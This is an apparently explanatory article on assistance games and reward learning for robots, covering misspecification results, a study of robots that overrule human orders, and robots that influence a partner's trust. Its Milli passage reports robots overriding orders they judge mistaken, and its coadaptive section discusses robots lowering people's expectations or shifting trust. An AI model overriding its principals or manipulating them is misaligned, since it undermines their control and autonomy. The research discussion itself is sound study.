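Sixteen people then built a house alone and with three assistants, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it would remove others like them.

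The study shows that an assistant can start without knowing the goal and still give real help in a complicated task. It is weaker evidence that planning under uncertainty was the reason, because AssistanceZero practised extensively with a simulated partner and learned the correct house during training, while the imitating assistant had only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant to copy. None of the assistants started with its own house as the goal, so the study had no counterpart to the non-learner. The researchers also gave participants their goals, as a plan on the screen, and a person who is still deciding what to build would be harder to help.

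### Learning over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find the best way to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such guarantee for algorithms that run in a reasonable time. In its version, the game repeats for many rounds, and the human's preference can change each round. The human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant responds to the action without seeing the preference, and then both see the reward.

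An assistant's policy here works like a menu, with one response for each action the human might take. The human chooses the item that best suits their current preference. An extra item helps less when the menu is already long, so an algorithm can find a good menu without checking every possible one. Over enough rounds, the pair is guaranteed an average reward close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most computer scientists think is false.

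Learning can be slow. Halving the bound on the average shortfall from that 63% takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, it takes only four times as many.

The proof requires that the set of actions be finite and that the human's preferences not change in response to what the assistant does. Someone who grew to like what the assistant kept choosing would violate the second condition. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, whereas a household robot may never learn how satisfied its owner was. The human has to follow an algorithm too, recalculating the best menu as the game goes on and choosing actions to match it, so the guarantee doesn't cover a person who simply does what seems sensible.

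## When does learning the partner's reward fail, and should the robot adopt it?

A robot that learns from its partner's choices can infer the wrong reward function, which an adaptive learner would then pursue. This can happen even if the robot has a perfect model of how people choose, because different reward functions can lead to the same choices.

Two soldiers in the search task can weigh health differently and still use armour with the same probability at every site, so the robot could not tell them apart however long it watched. Suppose the first has a weight of 0.4 on health but minds an injury twice as much as usual, so the penalty is 8 for an injury and 6 for using armour. The second has a weight of 0.57 and the usual penalties but chooses more consistently, with a rationality coefficient of 1.4 instead of 1.

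The robot often doesn't need to identify its partner's exact reward function. As Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it only needs every reward function that fits the evidence to lead to the same decision. Both soldiers want armour when the chance of a threat is above 75%, so the same advice suits both. The difference between their reward functions would matter in a new task. Suppose the soldiers can save time by getting tired, and both rate the harm of tiredness at 10. The first would accept tiredness, because its penalty is 4 and the penalty for the delay is 6. The second would rather wait, because the penalty for tiredness is 5.7 and the penalty for the delay is 4.3.

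### When people don't choose as the model expects

The robot's model of how the person chooses will also be somewhat wrong, since nobody follows an exponential formula exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when such an error is harmless. The robot looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its model were right. The model is robust to the error if every reward function the robot could find this way ranks all policies in the same order as the person's true one. In a weaker version, the reward functions need only agree on which policies are best. Both versions also require that the model can account for anything the person might do, and that it leads to the right answer when it contains no error.

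A model in which people always pick the best option fails even the weaker test, whatever the error. The bounded rationality model passes the weaker test as long as people take every action at least some of the time and the best one most often. The tower builders in Kwon and colleagues' experiment don't meet this condition, because they usually chose the design with the lower expected score. The bounded rationality model passes the stricter test only if the rationality coefficient is its only error.

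A wrong coefficient is harmless in that proof because the robot can compensate by scaling all rewards up or down, which leaves their order unchanged. The search robot can't do this because its two weights must add up to 1. Suppose a soldier has a weight of 0.8 and a coefficient of 0.5, but the robot assumes a coefficient of 1. When choosing alone, the soldier behaves like someone with a coefficient of 1 and a weight of 0.66 at sites with a 90% chance of a threat, or 0.85 at sites with a 10% chance. The robot would probably estimate a weight between these two, which is a fairly mild error.

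Learning the partner's reward fails under every standard model if the robot assumes the wrong discount factor, the number by which a planner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In an invented example, a rehabilitation patient can rest, which is worth 1 point, or do an exercise that hurts now and brings a benefit of 100 points one step later. The patient values the pain at −95 points and has a discount factor of 0.95, so the exercise is worth −95 + 0.95 × 100 = 0 points. Under the bounded rationality model, the patient rests 73% of the time.

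A robot that assumes a factor of 0.90 values the benefit at 90. To explain the same behaviour, it has to estimate the pain at 90 instead of 95. It will predict this patient's choices about this exercise perfectly. But if a new treatment hurts just as much and brings an immediate benefit of 93, the robot will value it at 3 points and recommend it, even though it is worth −2 to the patient, who would rather rest.

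Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, although they had expected in 2022 that it would. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, the robot can't be sure of learning a reward function less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true if the robot is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

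This result is a worst case. When the error is tiny, the proof depends on reward functions with huge gains and losses that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate suggest that a designer might avoid the problem by excluding such functions in advance, provided that the person's true reward function isn't one of them. The search robot is less vulnerable because it learns only one weight and models the soldier as considering only the current site. A household robot learning dozens of weights from long sequences of actions would be more vulnerable.

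### Goals and options that the model leaves out

A learned reward function can only include goals that someone has put into the robot's model. Suppose the armoured robot breaks down doors, and the soldier doesn't want this done where families live. Each time the soldier enters a family's house without the robot, a recommender whose model includes only health and time would infer that the soldier doesn't mind being injured. It might then recommend against using the robot in abandoned buildings too.

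*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines, among other questions, how much harm a missing goal can do. In its simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, and the person has a reward weight for each. The person tends to give good orders but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under its estimate, even if the person ordered something else.

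When its model included the right features, this robot earned more reward than one that always obeyed, because it learned to overrule the person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible learning robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and equals it only if the two always act alike. Both results assume that the robot's model is correct. When the researchers left features out of the model, the robot overruled good orders that depended on those features, and could earn less reward than the obedient robot.

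Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot obeyed more often than it would have with exactly the right features, still earned more than the obedient robot, and eventually learned to ignore the irrelevant ones. A designer who isn't sure whether people care about broken doors should therefore include them as a feature.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

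In the search task, a flat battery could have the same effect. Suppose the recommender considers weights of 0.3 and 0.8 equally likely, trust is 0.5, and the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat. The recommender suggests using the armoured robot, but that robot's battery is flat, so a cautious soldier with a weight of 0.8 has to go in without it. If the recommender has no information about the battery, it will treat this as a refusal. A refusal here is about 180 times as likely from a reckless soldier with a weight of 0.3 as from the cautious one, so this single misreading lowers the probability the recommender assigns to the correct weight from 50% to under 1%.

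Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four simulated grids, where a robot learned from a demonstrated path how much to avoid lava. The errors usually made no difference to the robot's later performance, and the median loss was zero for every type of error, but a few losses were very large. The largest occurred when the person couldn't choose the best path and the person's and robot's lists of options each included paths missing from the other. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one on the robot's list, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

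A realistic misunderstanding can be enough to make reward learning fail. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the square marked as the goal. The best path avoided the lava and never reached that square, so the person demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the best path and rejected it, so it learned a very inaccurate reward function.

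Some errors cancel out on average. If the person would pick the same option from a long list as from a short one, mistaking the long list for the short one does exactly as much harm as the reverse mistake does good. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely. This result doesn't apply to a robot that always makes the same mistake, for instance by assuming that shoppers see everything on the shelf.

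### How can a robot notice that nothing fits?

The clearest warning that the robot may have failed to learn its partner's reward is that the partner makes a choice the robot thought impossible. Freedman and colleagues argue that the robot should then stop relying on what it has learned and return to a safe default policy.

Milli and colleagues offer a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it checks whether any set of weights would make the ordered action the best of the ten available actions. If the model contains only one feature, for example, the best action must be the one with the most or the least of that feature. An order to take any of the other eight suggests that the person cares about something else. If nearly all ten orders pass this check, the robot starts to act on its own estimate.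 Otherwise it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary learning robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

The test works because there are ten actions to choose from. With only two, as in the search task, some weight can explain almost any single choice, so the robot would have to compare choices across sites. A soldier who uses armour in an abandoned building with a 30% chance of a threat should have a weight above 0.77. If the same soldier enters a family's house without armour when the chance is 90%, the weight should be below 0.53, so no single weight fits both choices. A robot that assumes people make mistakes could still attribute one of these choices to carelessness, but as the pattern continued, its estimate of the rationality coefficient would fall. Fisac and colleagues' drone treats such a fall as a sign that its own model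 may be wrong.

A recommender has no orders to follow when it gets this warning, but it could show the drone's reading without advice or ask the soldier what it has missed. An assistance game doesn't remove the problem, because a robot can't assign any prior probability to a goal that its model leaves out.

None of these checks would catch the flat battery, because the soldier did something the robot thought possible and a weight of 0.3 explains it perfectly. The robot would notice its mistake only after the soldier had used armour at other sites. Meanwhile, an adaptive learner might advise a cautious person to take risks. To catch such errors sooner, the robot needs to know about the battery, or at least to ask before making a large change to its estimate.

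### Should the robot pursue what it has learned?

If the robot has learned the soldier's weights correctly, the best argument for adopting them is that the soldier is the one who gets hurt. In Experiment 2, where the robots started with a poor guess, people also trusted the adaptive learner much more than the two robots that kept their own goals.

Bhat and colleagues warn that a person's own weights may not suit the task. If hostages are waiting in the last building, a soldier who uses armour everywhere delays their rescue. The case for adopting a person's weights is therefore strongest when that person bears the consequences, as a rehabilitation patient mostly does.

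A robot that keeps changing its weights may also be harder to predict. Bhat and Shi suggested this as one reason people in Experiment 1 intended to rely less on the adaptive learner, but their experiment didn't test it. A designer could reduce the problem by having the robot change its weights only between missions or announce each change.

Another argument comes from the simulated pairs in which the human and robot were both extremely cautious and trust was still low. Bhat and colleagues responded with a suggested compromise between the person's weights and the robot's, but they haven't worked out the details or tested it.

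One simple version would average the two sets of weights. Suppose the soldier's weight on health is 0.95 and the designer's is 0.7. The average is 0.825, and at that weight armour is worth using when the chance of a threat is above 21%. Suppose also that the drone reports a 90% chance of a threat at 10 sites and 10% at the other 30, and that its reports are accurate on average. Trust starts at 0.5 and changes in the same equal steps as before, and the soldier follows all the advice.

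| | Full adoption (w = 0.95) | Average (w = 0.825) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where the robot recommends armour | 40 | 10 |
| Advice that looks right afterwards | 12 | 36 |
| Trust at the end | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Expected injuries | 0 | 3 |
| Expected cost by the soldier's weights | 20 | 33.5 |

The compromise more than doubles the soldier's final trust, but it also gets the soldier shot at three times. By the soldier's own weights, the mission's total penalty is two thirds higher than with full adoption. Trust rises only because, under the model's assumptions, people resent precautions that turn out to be unnecessary and consider an injury no worse than a wasted delay. A soldier who saw this table beforehand would probably choose full adoption, even though the compromise scores better on trust. The robot might do better to keep giving the cautious advice and explain that most precautions will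 turn out to be unnecessary.

The compromise makes more sense when the designer has a good reason for the other weight, such as the hostages. The robot is then balancing different people's interests, and the designer should be able to say whose interests the extra weight on time represents.

### A robot that can change its partner

A robot that models how its actions affect a person's trust can also choose actions to influence that trust. The search robots already do this to some extent, since they count the future value of trust when they plan. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes going much further, with a robot that would estimate the person's trust, expectations and comfort from signs such as posture or facial expression. Its reward would include both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction. If trust were falling, for example, the robot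 might work more slowly to win it back.

Such a robot can raise its reward by doing the job better or by making the person easier to satisfy, for example by lowering their expectations and then exceeding them. Tsoi and colleagues use the term "influential inseparability" for the problem that a robot that can influence someone for the better can use the same means to influence them for the worse. They argue that modelling this influence explicitly is safer, because robots affect people anyway and a designer can only limit an effect that the model includes. For future work, they suggest limiting how quickly the robot may change a person's trust, or penalising it for reducing the person's autonomy.

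The limit on how quickly trust can change would rule out sudden but not slow manipulation. It could also interfere when trust should change quickly, for instance when a robot's sensor has failed and the person should stop relying on the robot.

Tsoi and colleagues also ran a small study in which students steered a four-legged robot around obstacles after being told to drive it either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. People can evidently see when a robot is moving badly. The study doesn't address the much harder question of whether a robot could shift what someone values.

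A person might be more easily swayed by a robot that seems to understand human values. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* with 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each participant sat between two robot heads and chose which of two keywords better described a set of images. The robots then gave their own answers, and the participant could switch. Between rounds, one robot talked about what other pictures meant in human life, such as how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you, while the other commented on features like the pastel colours. Most participants (82%) correctly identified the first robot as more aware of values.

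| Who disagreed with the participant | Share of trials in which the participant switched |
|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.83% |
| Only the other robot | 1.02% |
| Both robots | 22.73% |

The value-aware robot had no significant advantage. The two middle rows amount to three switches in 106 trials and one in 98. Participants rated the value-aware robot as more loyal and looked at it significantly more than at the other robot while it was describing a picture, but they didn't follow it more. They switched far more often, and took longer to answer, when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did.

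The researchers chose keywords that fitted the images about equally well, so participants lost nothing by switching. People might be less willing to switch when they care about the decision. The value-aware robot never learned anything about the participant's own values, so the experiment can't show how much influence a robot that learned and adapted to them would have. It does suggest that designers should be careful about surrounding one person with several robots that all give the same advice.

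### What if there is no single reward function to learn?

All of these methods assume that the person has a reward function, even if the robot can't find it. Tsoi and colleagues doubt that a fixed reward function can capture what people want, because satisfaction depends on expectations and on what has happened before. For example, people often prefer a robot that improves over time to one that gets worse, even if both get the same amount done.

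A deeper objection is that some values may be incommensurable, with no exchange rate between them. Suppose a soldier can't decide between a bruised rib and a ten-minute delay. For many people, cutting the delay by one second wouldn't settle the choice, as it should if the two were exactly equally bad. A soldier like this has no precise weight on health, and a robot that reports a weight of 0.7 has made up the number.

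The dependence on history is easier to address. A designer can let the reward function's weights vary with the situation, as Bhat and colleagues did in their 2025 simulations, or include past events in the description of the current state. Either change makes the reward function harder to learn, but a reward function can still represent the partner's preferences.

The best reply to the problem of incommensurable values builds on Skalse and Abate's point that a robot rarely needs a unique reward function. Suppose every weight between 0.6 and 0.8 seems equally reasonable to the soldier. All of these weights favour armour when the chance of a threat is above 67%, and none do when it is below 25%. Since the drone's readings are mostly near 10% or 90%, the robot can give clear advice at most sites without knowing an exact weight. At a site with a 50% chance, it can describe the trade-off and let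 the soldier decide.

This works for a recommender because a person makes the final choice. A robot arm that has to move now, or a car about to brake, can't hand the decision back. Tsoi and colleagues score the task and the person's satisfaction separately, but acknowledge that the best policy for one may not be the best for the other, so the robot still has to balance them. If the person has no settled way to trade one off against the other, the designer has to supply one, and the robot will be acting partly on the designer's values however much it has learned about its partner.
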